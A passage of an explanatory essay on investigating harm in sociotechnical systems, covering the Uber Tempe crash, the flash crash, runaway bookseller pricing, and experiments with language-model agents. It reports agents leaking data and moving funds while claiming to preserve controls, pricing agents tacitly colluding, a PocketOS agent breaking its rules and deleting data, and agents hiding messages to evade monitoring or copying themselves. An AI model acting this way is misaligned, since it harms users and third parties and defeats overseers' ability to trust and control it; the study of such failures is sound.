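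*Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025) uses four frames designed for algorithms in organisations. The algorithmic frame covers the model, its data and software, and its performance measures. The operational frame adds the person who supervises the tool, what that person can see of it, and what they can do to correct it. The organisational frame adds management, training, contracts and complaints procedures, and the institutional frame adds laws, standards and unwritten rules.

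*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) is about testing AI systems rather than investigating accidents. Its capability layer covers what a system produces when tested on its own, its human-interaction layer covers what happens when people use the system, and its systemic layer covers the system's effects on society, the economy and the environment. For a chatbot that gives medical advice, testers would ask how often it is wrong, then whether people act on its mistakes, and then how widespread use affects public health.

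| What it covers | Rasmussen | De Troya and colleagues | Weidinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technology | The work itself | Algorithmic | Capability |
| People at the point of use | Staff | Operational | Human interaction |
| The organisation | Management; company | Organisational | No layer of its own |
| Rules and wider society | Regulators and associations; government | Institutional | Systemic |

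The match is only rough. Rasmussen's upper levels contain people whose decisions help to produce an accident, but society appears in Weidinger and colleagues' systemic layer mainly as something that an AI system affects. An investigator who used their three layers could easily overlook the managers who deployed the system. Rasmussen's 1997 list has no level for a machine that makes decisions, so a self-driving car would belong to both the work level and the staff level. The institutional frame is not always larger than the organisational one, since it also includes rules that only one office observes. For an AI agent inside a firm, de Troya and colleagues' frames probably fit best, with Rasmussen's upper levels added when a regulator could have intervened.

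### What gets lost between scales

People who work at one scale have to simplify what happens at the others. An agency that orders software cannot pass on everything its caseworkers know about their clients, and the programmers could not use it all. De Troya and colleagues call it a misabstraction when the simplified version omits something critical and the finished product causes trouble in the original setting as a result. For instance, a decision tool may replace some of the conversation between a caseworker and a jobseeker. If the caseworker learnt about the jobseeker's circumstances through that conversation, the designers have unknowingly removed a source of information.

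De Troya and colleagues' main case is a tender from UWV, the Dutch public employment service, for a system to match jobseekers with vacancies using a standard list of skills. The tender has 17 documents, six of which set out requirements for the system. For each frame, they identify what the tender left out, how the supplier's understanding of UWV would then differ from actual conditions there, what the product would be unable to do as a result, and who might suffer.

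They found an omission in every frame. The tender promises better matches but sets no standard for how good they must be, and does not ask the supplier to compare results for different groups of jobseekers. Caseworkers may send the supplier feedback on matches, but it is unclear whether they will be able to see why the system made each match. Jobseekers have no way to complain through the system. The tender cites data-protection law in detail but does not mention anti-discrimination law.

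De Troya and colleagues then follow the effects from frame to frame. They call this a sociotechnical stack trace, after the list of nested function calls that programmers read when a program fails. Because the tender omits discrimination law, the supplier has no contractual duty to check for bias, so biased recommendations may reach jobseekers. Frustrated jobseekers complain to a caseworker, who may be unable to interpret the match. The developers don't hear about the complaints and may conclude that the system works well. The harm would appear at the caseworker's desk, and a test of the algorithm might detect it, but the omission that allowed it would be in the tender.

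UWV had not yet built the system, so the case shows only how harm could arise. The law against discrimination also binds UWV whether or not a tender cites it, and the researchers accept that the agency may already have a complaints procedure. They need to assume only that a supplier will tend to build what the contract specifies, which is plausible. They add that omissions also have causes. For example, staff may avoid raising discrimination because they fear blame. This is speculation, since tender documents cannot show why something was left out.

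### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates transport accidents without assigning blame, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, Macrae (2022) reanalysed the crash using 48 reports, including the NTSB's files, Uber's own documents and detailed news coverage.

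The driving system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time, it lost the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. It also had no way to assign a destination to a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.5 seconds left, it classified her as a stationary object, and with 1.2 seconds left, it detected an emergency. Uber had programmed a one-second delay at this point to filter out false alarms and reduce hard braking. When the delay ended, a crash was certain. The designers had ruled out emergency braking when a crash was certain because they expected the human operator to intervene, but the alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 3.5 metres away. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was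 driving.

If we draw the boundary around the car, the source of the harm is the design of the driving system. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber later told the NTSB its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is Uber's own estimate, but it suggests that better software alone could have saved her.

Including the operator in the system changes the finding. The car was experimental, so Uber expected its software to fail at times and relied on the operator as the safeguard. Her phone was streaming a television show. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked away from the road 23 times. She last looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact. It concluded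 that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone.

At the scale of the company, the same distraction was something Uber should have expected. The NTSB describes it as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop watching a machine that usually works. Macrae reports that Uber's cars had driven this test circuit about 50,000 times. In October 2017 Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. It had recordings that would have shown inattention, but rarely checked them. It had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager, and its operators could not halt testing when they saw a problem. The NTSB lists Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributes all of them to an inadequate safety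 culture.

Uber trained its operators to watch for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, whom they met regularly during tests, but its driving system did not properly account for them. This is close to de Troya and colleagues' idea of misabstraction, because one part of the company had critical knowledge that was missing from what another part built.

A wider system boundary includes the authorities. The NTSB lists insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department as a contributing factor. According to Macrae, Uber had chosen Arizona partly for its light regulation, after California revoked the company's licences for breaking its rules. The NTSB also criticises the federal road-safety regulator, which had asked developers only for voluntary self-assessments, but does not list the regulator's conduct as a contributing factor. Of its six recommendations, the NTSB addressed two to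 that regulator, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle administrators and one to Uber. It named an individual's conduct as the probable cause but addressed most of its recommendations to government, which is consistent if the best place to prevent a harm need not be where it began.

The NTSB's treatment of the street is less satisfactory. The strip between the two carriageways had brick paving that looked like a path, next to signs that forbade crossing. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. After the crash, Tempe replaced the bricks with rocks that are hard to walk on. The NTSB lists Herzberg's crossing, and her impairment by drugs, as a contributing factor, but not the paving, perhaps because it could not establish how she had reached the strip. Drawing the system's boundary to include a pedestrian's choice but not the path in front of her makes the choice look more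 reckless.

Macrae's framework, SOTEC, sorts these factors by domain of risk rather than by scale. It has five domains: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural. An epistemic failure does not belong to any one scale, because programmers, managers and regulators can all have gaps in what they know. The framework helps investigators avoid treating every problem above the level of the car as "management". Ansell's *The AI Two-Step* recommends it as a model for examining the technology's failures first and then the technology's interaction with the organisation around it. However, Macrae built the framework from the crash it explains, so that crash cannot be used to test it. His later paper, *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, extends it to healthcare through interviews with developers, clinicians, managers and regulators. The interviews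 give the framework a wider base, but people's views about risk are weaker evidence than the reconstruction of an actual harm.

### An experiment on the organisation around an agent

Researchers can't rerun the Tempe crash with a better-run company to see whether Herzberg would have survived, but they can give software agents the same task and change the organisation around them. *Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, October 2026) did this with 210 workplace tasks and six language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each task put a "worker" agent in a simulated workplace with files, funds, databases and approval records, and gave it a chance to do damage.

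The researchers varied three influences on the worker: messages from its user, who acted as its supervisor; messages from other agents, which acted as its colleagues; and its long-term memory of earlier events. Each could be protective, neutral or adverse. A protective colleague might recommend checking an approval, while an adverse one would recommend skipping it. The team ran every task under 16 of the 27 possible combinations, for a total of 3,360 test cases per model. An AI judge decided whether the worker had disclosed protected information, carried out a destructive operation or failed to deliver the work properly. The judge matched human labels 95% to 98% of the time on 200 sample runs for each outcome.

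Under neutral conditions, the worker did at least one of these things in 26.7% of runs. The table gives the increase, in percentage points, when one influence changed from protective to adverse while the other two stayed neutral.

| Influence changed | Disclosure | Destructive operation | Deficient work | Any of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | +46.8 | +45.9 | +34.7 | +42.7 |
| Colleagues | +21.4 | +47.5 | +34.1 | +39.8 |
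| Memory | +36.8 | +36.6 | +33.4 | +33.5 |

All six models moved in the same direction on every measure, but by very different amounts. When the supervisor was adverse rather than neutral, the overall rate rose from 30.0% to 74.8% for GPT-5.2 and from 12.9% to 21.4% for Tencent's HY-3. The choice of model therefore still matters a great deal, even though testing GPT-5.2 in isolation would miss most of the variation in its behaviour.

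In one pair of runs, the same model did the same task with different colleagues. It withheld a confidential packet and sent only status notes when its colleagues were protective. When they were adverse, it ran a disclosure procedure five times, transferring 600 units of funds and sending five emails outside the firm, while claiming in its messages that it was preserving the controls. Only the model, as the worker, could use tools in these experiments, so a log of its actions would show an agent that leaked data by itself. Its colleagues' encouragement would appear only in the messages it had received.

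Luo and colleagues compare the effect of an adverse supervisor to that of abusive bosses on human staff. The comparison is strained because the supervisor both treated the worker badly and asked it to act before approval, disclose restricted material or run risky operations. Some of the effect is therefore obedience to a bad request, and the experiment cannot separate this from the effect of pressure or tone. The researchers also warn that agents lack the resentment and sense of injustice that explain how people respond to abusive bosses.

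The influences also interacted. Disclosure rose from 16.5% of runs with no adverse influence to 60.1% with two, then fell to 50.3% with all three. The researchers suggest that a further adverse message adds little once such messages dominate, but they did not test this. When the worker had an adverse memory, adding a protective supervisor and colleagues raised the overall rate of unsafe behaviour by 14.5 percentage points. An investigator who traces an incident to an adverse memory therefore cannot assume that better supervision would have prevented it.

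### Where to stop

An investigation can go wrong by stopping at the scale where the harm is visible. According to *Models and methods for collision analysis*, critics have long accused road-crash investigators of concentrating on the driver's behaviour and missing many of the other factors. If the Tempe inquiry had ended with the operator, Uber would have dismissed her and put somebody else alone in the car with the same software and the same long, uneventful shifts. A firm that replaces a model after a leak makes the same mistake if it gives the new model the old one's memory and colleagues.

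The opposite error is to keep widening the boundary until everything is a cause. One could widen it to include Uber's competitors and their investors, who wanted returns, and then blame the death on competition. Competition may have encouraged Uber to put only one person in each car, but it did not compel it to. Other companies tested self-driving cars under similar pressure, and Fortune reports that some of them, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two. Comparing a case with others that faced the same conditions is a good way to check very broad explanations. Rasmussen's claim that another act would have released the accident is harder to check, because no single accident can show what would have happened later. The claim may be true of Uber's testing programme as a whole, but an attentive operator would probably have saved Herzberg that night.

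Rasmussen's own method does set a limit, because the investigator starts with a particular hazard and identifies who was in a position to control it. The investigator then finds out what each of them was trying to achieve, what they could have done and what they knew about the danger. (AcciMap, a diagram that arranges such decisions by level, grew out of this work.) This rule excludes the company that streamed the television show, which had no control over the test. It includes Arizona, which could have required a safety plan before Uber's cars went on the road, and the city, which could alter the street. The rule's weakness is that a legislature can in principle control almost anything, so it helps to identify a specific measure that the person or body had the power to take.

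Kroes and colleagues count something as part of a system if the system needs it to perform its function and somebody could design it. This criterion gives a similar result for Uber's operators and Arizona's permits. It is less useful for influences that a system does not need, such as adverse messages from other agents. Simon's approach handles those better. The investigator follows strong links wherever they lead and cuts weak ones, but must specify how weak a link has to be before it is cut. Philosophers have separate rules for where a causal explanation may stop.

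De Troya and colleagues would also ask who draws the boundary, since that person or group can impose their own priorities. A company that investigates itself has an interest in drawing the boundary around only one employee or one supplier's model. Publishing what the inquiry excluded, and why, makes the boundary easier to challenge. The NTSB did some of this by stating in its report that the operator's licence and experience, fatigue, the car's mechanical condition and the emergency response played no part in the outcome.

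These rules sometimes conflict, as they do for California. The state helped send the tests to Arizona by revoking Uber's licences, so its decision was strongly linked to the presence of Uber's cars in Tempe. But California had no authority over roads there. Someone who wants to make testing in Arizona safer can leave California out, but someone who wants to know why a company could escape one state's rules by moving to another has to include it.

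## Harm from interactions: feedback, coupling and emergence

An investigator who follows strong links and cuts weak ones assumes that each part passes on trouble roughly in proportion to what it receives. That assumption fails in some systems. Two parts can push each other far beyond anything their owners wanted, although each one, examined alone, does exactly what its maker intended. Researchers call this kind of harm emergent. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines emergent behaviour as behaviour of a whole system that arises through the interaction of its components and cannot be deduced from any single component. Someone who knows both the parts and the links between them may still find an emergent harm easy to explain, and a well-known case from 2011 can be explained with one multiplication.

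### Two sellers and a book about flies

In April 2011, a researcher in a Berkeley biology laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. Eisen, the head of the laboratory, watched the listing for about a week and uses those observations to explain the price in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*.

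Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. If bordeebook's price is *b*, profnath's next price is 0.9983*b*, and bordeebook's next price is

1.270589 × 0.9983 × *b* ≈ 1.2684*b*.

Both prices therefore rose by about 27% a day and doubled in just under three days. The rule fits the recorded prices closely. From the first price in the listing, it predicts a bordeebook price of $3,536,674 two rounds later, and Eisen saw $3,536,675.57. After eight more rounds, the predicted price is within $50 of the peak of $23,698,655.93, which the book reached on 18 April. Somebody apparently noticed the next day, because profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97.

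Presumably profnath wanted to be the cheapest by a small margin. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not own a copy and planned to buy profnath's and resell it, so it charged enough to cover the purchase and relied on its better ratings to attract a buyer. Either policy is a sensible way to sell a book to people who compare prices. Against a rival with a fixed price of $100, profnath would have settled at $99.83 and bordeebook at $127.06.

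The two policies form a feedback loop, in which a change in one part returns to it through other parts. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives the example of software that predicts house prices. The predictions influence what people pay, and those payments influence the next predictions. Asking which seller started the loop does little good, since every rise in one seller's price followed a rise in the other's. It is more useful to look at the product of the two multipliers, because prices keep rising whenever it is greater than 1, whichever seller moves first.

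Changing the link between the two prices stops their runaway growth. If bordeebook had based its price on what it paid for its stock, there would have been no loop. If it had added a fixed $28.74 (the gap between the two prices after the reset) instead of 27%, its next price would have been 0.9983*b* + 28.74, where *b* is its current price. The daily increase would have shrunk steadily, and the price could never have passed 28.74 ÷ 0.0017, or about $16,900. That is still absurd for this book, so stopping the growth may not be enough to make the outcome reasonable.

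A price cap on either seller would also stop the increase. If bordeebook capped its price at $200, profnath's price would stop at $199.66. If profnath had the cap instead, its price would stop at $200 and bordeebook's at $254.12. Eisen notes that neither program had a sanity check of this kind.

The case also shows a simple form of nonlinearity, where effects are out of proportion to their causes. If bordeebook's multiplier had been 1.001, both prices would have drifted slowly down, but at 1.003 they would have risen without limit. An investigator who expects a large harm to come from a large fault could easily overlook a difference of 0.002 in one setting.

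### The flash crash

Coupling is how quickly and directly a change in one part forces a change in another. The booksellers were loosely coupled, since each responded only once a day. Starting from $134.97, they would have needed 51 days to reach $23.7 million, during which either could have looked at the listing. People have much less time to intervene in financial markets. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour.

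*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of the US futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC, reconstructs the day. Traders were already nervous about European government debt. The value of orders to buy E-Minis, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, had fallen by 55% since the morning. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. When the company had previously sold on this scale, it used some manual orders and algorithms that also considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the sale took 20 minutes.

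High-frequency traders probably bought the first contracts and soon began to sell them. Their trading raised the volume, and the program responded by selling faster. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) traces the crash to this feedback loop. The loop's strength depends on how much trading each sale sets off. Suppose that every contract the program sold led to *k* contracts of trading within a minute, including the sale itself. The program would then sell 0.09*k* more contracts in the next minute. If *k* were 5, an invented figure, the program would sell at about 1.8 times its rate without the loop. If *k* were above about 11, sales would keep growing until something else stopped them.

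The program in effect used trading volume to estimate how much selling the market could absorb, but volume was a poor indicator. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, but bought only about 200 more than they sold, and the price fell by 1.7%.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the contract for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that traders could still place, change or cancel orders during such a halt, and that an auction then set a new starting price. Prices steadied and began to rise. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, as prices recovered. The same order did much less damage once buyers had returned, which suggests that the speed of the links mattered as much as the size of the sale. This is only one event,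 though, and buyers might have returned without the halt.

By then the trouble had spread to the stock market, because traders who profit from price differences between markets had been buying the cheap futures and selling the matching shares. This was a cascade, in which trouble in one part of a system sets off trouble in the next. Many firms that usually stood ready to buy shares had systems that paused trading automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was happening. Each pause protected the firm that made it, but together they removed most of the buyers for some shares. The remaining sell orders met placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use, and some shares sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

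An investigator who started with the most severe price changes would have found cautious firms acting sensibly. The selling pressure had come from another market, and only records accurate to the second could show the order of events. The crash also complicates general advice to install automatic pauses, because one pause that applied to every trader in a market was followed by a recovery, while separate pauses by individual firms made the crash worse.

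Kirilenko and colleagues examined records of every account that traded the E-Mini on that day and the three days before. When prices fell, the usual relationship between holdings and price changes stayed the same for high-frequency traders but shifted for the slower intermediaries whom they call market makers. Together, the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts net, while the fund wanted to sell 75,000. Ordinary trading could therefore cope with ordinary sales, but it could not absorb this one at that speed.

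### Pricing agents that avoid price wars

The booksellers and the fund used programs with fixed rules, whereas agents built on language models adapt to results and to one another. An investigator who tests such an agent after an incident may find that it no longer behaves as it did during the incident, and removing one agent may change how the rest behave.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of agents sell competing products. In each round, an agent saw both agents' prices and its own sales and profit, wrote notes for its next turn and set a price. The agents could not exchange messages, and nobody told them how demand worked or that their rival was a program.

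Each unit cost 1 to supply. Economists compare prices in such a market with two benchmarks. At the competitive price, neither seller could earn more in a single round by changing its price alone. The monopoly price is the one that a single owner of both products would choose. If *s* is each seller's share of all potential customers at the price in question, the benchmarks are the solutions of

competitive price = 1 + 0.25 ÷ (1 − *s*)

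monopoly price = 1 + 0.25 ÷ (1 − 2*s*)

which come to 1.47 and 1.92. The 0.25 reflects how different the two products are to customers. The formulas differ because a competing seller that raises its price loses some customers to its rival, while a monopolist keeps the customers who switch.

The researchers told every agent to maximise long-run profit and to explore different strategies. One version of the instructions added that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability. The other added a reminder that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Neither mentioned collusion, retaliation or price wars. GPT-4 agents completed 21 runs of 300 rounds with each version, and both versions led to prices above the competitive level. With the reminder, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds. Without it, prices were higher and total profit came close to a monopolist's.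 Even without the reminder, agents answered correctly 20 times out of 20 when asked whether undercutting sells more.

The agents' notes suggested a reason, because nearly all the notes that mentioned price wars expressed a wish to avoid them. To test this, Fish and colleagues restarted finished runs from an early round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence warning against price wars, and let it set a price again. The agent then charged substantially more. This is better evidence than the notes alone, which might not have affected the price. Prices were also high when the team repeated the version without the reminder on a different model, GPT-5.2, in February 2026. They averaged 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

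In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) used another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, to test whether three changes to the market would remove the high prices. One was a warning in the prompt that somebody was monitoring the market. Another was a hidden penalty that reduced an agent's profit if it kept overcharging, without telling it why. The last was a third seller that set random prices around the old competitive level. The table covers seven runs per condition. The index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price, and it accounts for the third seller lowering the competitive price to about 1.38.

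| Condition | Price without undercutting reminder | Index | Runs above competitive price | Price with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 | 1.40 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 | 1.45 |
| Hidden penalty | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 | 1.43 |
| Third seller | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 | 1.29 |

The penalty and the third seller brought prices close to or below the competitive level without changing the model or its instructions. The warning had less effect. These are small samples from one model, and Garra points out that a third seller adds ordinary competition as well as disturbing the pair. The final column also complicates the claim that the market was the source, because adding the reminder to both agents' instructions brought the average price below 1.47 with no intervention. For this model, the wording and the market together produced the high prices, and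 changing either one removed them. GPT-4 kept its prices high even with the reminder, so the same fix would not have worked there.

An agent's price also depends on which agents it competes with. Fish and colleagues paired agents with different instructions and found that the agent without the reminder charged less than it did against a copy of itself. A firm that tests its pricing agent only against a copy could therefore get a misleading result in either direction. Agents may also tacitly agree on things other than price. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several goods divided the market among themselves.

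### Conventions and committed minorities

Some harms depend on events that leave no trace. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. Two randomly paired agents at a time each chose a letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered only its last five meetings and did not know that it belonged to a group. With three of the four models, all the agents had settled on one letter by the fifteenth round, while Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

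The winning letter varied from run to run, which is a sign of path dependence, where early and sometimes accidental events determine which of several outcomes a system settles into. By the time the group agreed, every agent's memory contained only the winning letter, so an investigator who read all 24 memories then could not learn why that letter had won. That would require a log from the beginning, and even a complete log of one run would not show how easily it could have ended differently. Partly for this reason, the researchers repeated the experiment up to 40 times per model.

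Some letters won more often than chance would allow, even when individual agents had shown no preference. To find out why, the team reduced the list to the letters Q and M. In its first meeting, an agent running Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By the third meeting, the figure was 56.3%, because agents responded differently to mirror-image histories. After playing M against Q and then Q against M, an agent chose M 85% of the time, but with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Since agents usually repeat what has succeeded, M's small advantage grew until M tended to win.

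Ashery and colleagues conclude that a group can be biased when its members are not. Their agents were unbiased when their memories were empty, but a single agent already responded to certain histories in a biased way, and a tester could have found this without a group by supplying those histories. The group produced the histories and enough repetition to turn a slight preference into a unanimous one. A firm that tests its agents one at a time should therefore include the situations that other agents will put them in.

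Critics have objected that such results may be indistinguishable from data leakage, where a model reproduces its training data, and that repeating a word that has just worked is trivial for an agent. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the triviality charge overlooks the collective bias and the tipping points. This is a fair answer to that charge, but it doesn't show where the uneven responses to Q and M came from. They could well have come from the training data.

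The tipping points appeared when the researchers added committed agents, which always used the losing letter. The group stayed mixed until these agents reached a critical share, and then everybody switched. That share ranged from 2% (one agent in 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group already used. With one model, the group abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. The agent whose arrival tips a group does nothing that the other committed agents have not done, so an investigator who singles it out because it looks decisive in the record would be blaming it for when it arrived.

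### Failures that no single organisation can see

In all these experiments, one team owned every agent and could read every log. Firms whose agents deal with other firms' agents lack that advantage. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by Australia's Gradient Institute for the country's industry department, sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share. At one extreme, a single organisation governs all the agents and can change any of them. Under "federated governance", several organisations bring agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, and their conflicting incentives create new failures. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority, and failures can affect whole populations of agents.

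Reid and colleagues examine failures such as agents hiding messages in ordinary text to evade monitoring, and communication drifting until people can no longer follow it. Agents may also act faster than human supervisors can review their actions. In open environments, populations of agents may copy themselves, take over shared infrastructure or acquire abilities that no member has alone. The list is selective, and the researchers acknowledge gaps in the evidence for some of these risks, so it can help an investigator decide what to look for but not estimate how likely each failure is.

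Each failure would be hard to trace for a different reason. If two firms' agents coordinate through hidden messages, each firm holds only half of an exchange that looks harmless. If the agents' language has drifted, the logs may be complete but unreadable. If agents have overloaded a supervisor, the record will show that a person approved the harmful action, and to detect the overload an investigator would need to compare the number of requests with the time available to review them.

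Amazon's marketplace is a shared environment with agreed rules. Each bookseller could have capped its own price, but neither had authority over the other's program, and Eisen had to infer both pricing rules from public prices. Amazon could have compared the two price series or capped both. The five-second pause in 2010 was similarly limited, since it applied to futures and the exchange that imposed it did not run the stock market.

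### Normal accidents and known hazards

Some harms may be unavoidable if nobody can foresee how parts will interact. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that accidents are normal in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. He called them normal because small failures combine in ways that no designer anticipated, and the coupling leaves operators too little time to understand what is happening. He did not mean that such accidents are frequent.

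In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) interpret research on major disasters as showing that people knew about the hazards beforehand and did not act on them, for social, political and economic reasons. They reject the idea that such disasters are freak accidents caused by unforeseeable interactions. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that the rubber seals could fail in the cold, but the organisation did not bring this knowledge together. Boeing, under business pressure, cut back safety work on a new subsystem of the 737 MAX-8. It argued to regulators that the subsystem had performed well in a military tanker, although the new aircraft's version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots. With the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed and injured hospital patients in the 1980s, people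 discounted reports of earlier incidents because they were overconfident in the design.

These positions overlap more than they seem to. Kroll and colleagues cite Perrow with approval, and they follow the safety engineer Nancy Leveson in holding that an accident can happen when no component has failed. Much of the remaining disagreement disappears if one separates the hazard from the exact sequence of events. A trader could have known that selling $4.1 billion of futures without regard to price was dangerous in a nervous market, even though nobody could have predicted the exact minute or course of the flash crash. The fund that sold them had used a more careful method before.

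Kroll and colleagues illustrate the claim about known hazards with disasters that researchers had already studied for organisational failings, so their examples cannot show how often hazards are known in general. After a disaster, investigators also search old memos for warnings and tend to find them. To judge whether a warning deserved more attention, we would need to know how many similar warnings were not followed by a disaster. Their account is strongest where the knowledge was specific, as with the seals, and where somebody had a reason to suppress or ignore it.

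Perrow's account fits best when nobody knew that the interaction could cause harm. That may have been true of language-model pricing before 2024. A merchant who asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them into collusion would have received a firm no, as Fish and colleagues found, and several merchants could have acted in good faith while their agents kept prices high. Since the study made this hazard public, firms that set prices this way have had less excuse for surprise.

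### When to call a harm emergent

Calling a harm "emergent" can make it seem that nobody caused it. Chilton (2010), a member of the futures commission, said of the flash crash in the statement *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". Several things had gone wrong, but in 2015 the US Department of Justice accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a futures trader in London, of manipulating the E-Mini market with large sell orders that he placed and quickly cancelled. Researchers dispute whether those orders helped to set off the crash, but the case still shows the risk of deciding that nobody caused a harm before the search for causes is complete.

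The objection that calling a harm "emergent" excuses people is right only when an investigation stops at that label. If a harm emerged from links between parts, investigators can next ask who chose those links, because people choose most of them. Somebody at each bookseller decided to follow the other's price without a limit, and somebody at the fund tied its sales to trading volume. Daniel Glad, a US antitrust official, made the same point about pricing software in 2026 when he said "'The model did it' is not compliance" (quoted by Fish and colleagues).

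Anyone who calls a harm emergent should have to show that each part did what its makers and operators had set it up to do, and that changing only the links between the parts removes the harm. Without evidence on the parts, the harm may come from an ordinary fault that nobody has found yet. It may also come from several faults that happened to occur together, if there is no evidence on the links.

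| Case | Did each part meet its specification? | Does changing a link remove the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Booksellers | Apparently; both programs kept exactly to their multipliers | Yes, by calculation |
| Flash crash | The sell program did; market makers departed from their usual pattern | Probably; prices recovered after the pause, but only one event shows this |
| Pricing agents | Yes, if the specification was long-run profit | Largely, in small samples; for one model, so does rewording the instructions |
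| Naming game | Yes with an empty memory, but not if the letters were meant to be equal after any history | Untested; the researchers did not vary who met whom |
| PocketOS | No; the agent broke its written rules | A delay would have allowed recovery |

By this standard, the booksellers' prices are a clear case of emergent harm. The deletion at PocketOS is not, even though several parties contributed to it and it took only nine seconds.

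The test is weakest in its reliance on the specification, because a part can meet a bad specification and can easily meet a vague one. The fund's program followed its instruction to sell without regard to price or time, and that instruction caused much of the problem. So an investigator should also ask whether the specification covered the conditions the part was likely to encounter, including the behaviour of other programs. If it did not, the harm may still be emergent, but the person who wrote the specification should be listed as a contributor.

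## When a contributing factor counts as a cause

An investigator who follows the links between the parts of a system, and asks who chose them, ends up with a list of contributing factors, as in the PocketOS case. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have devised tests, built around puzzles about fires and thrown rocks, for deciding which factors are causes. These tests rule out fewer factors than an investigator might hope.

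### Would it have happened anyway?

Courts mostly use the but-for test, under which a factor caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, traces the idea to David Hume, who wrote in 1748 that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, English-speaking legal systems also require proximate cause, which excludes connections too remote or freakish to support liability. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, would use the word "cause" only for the factual question, because lawyers who mix it with the question of who should be liable tend to get both wrong.

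Wright and Puppe also argue that the but-for test fails when a harm has more causes than were needed to produce it. If two fires, each big enough to destroy a house, merge and burn it down, neither is a cause under the test, because the other would have destroyed the house anyway. The same would be true of two agents that sent the same deletion command at the same moment.

The but-for test also fails when a backup cause never takes effect. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it, so her throw fails the but-for test, although nearly everyone would say that she broke the bottle.

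Some lawyers try to save the test by describing the harm in more detail. They say that the house burned down at exactly this minute, or "by two fires", and that this exact event would not have happened without the first fire. Wright and Puppe reply that whoever adds such details has already decided what the causes were. Adding details could make anything a cause. If the description of an injury mentions that the victim was wearing a hat, the hat becomes necessary for the injury as described.

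### A necessary element of a sufficient set

Wright, a legal scholar, developed an alternative from earlier work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under the NESS test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set. More exactly, *c* caused *e* if there is a set *S* of conditions such that

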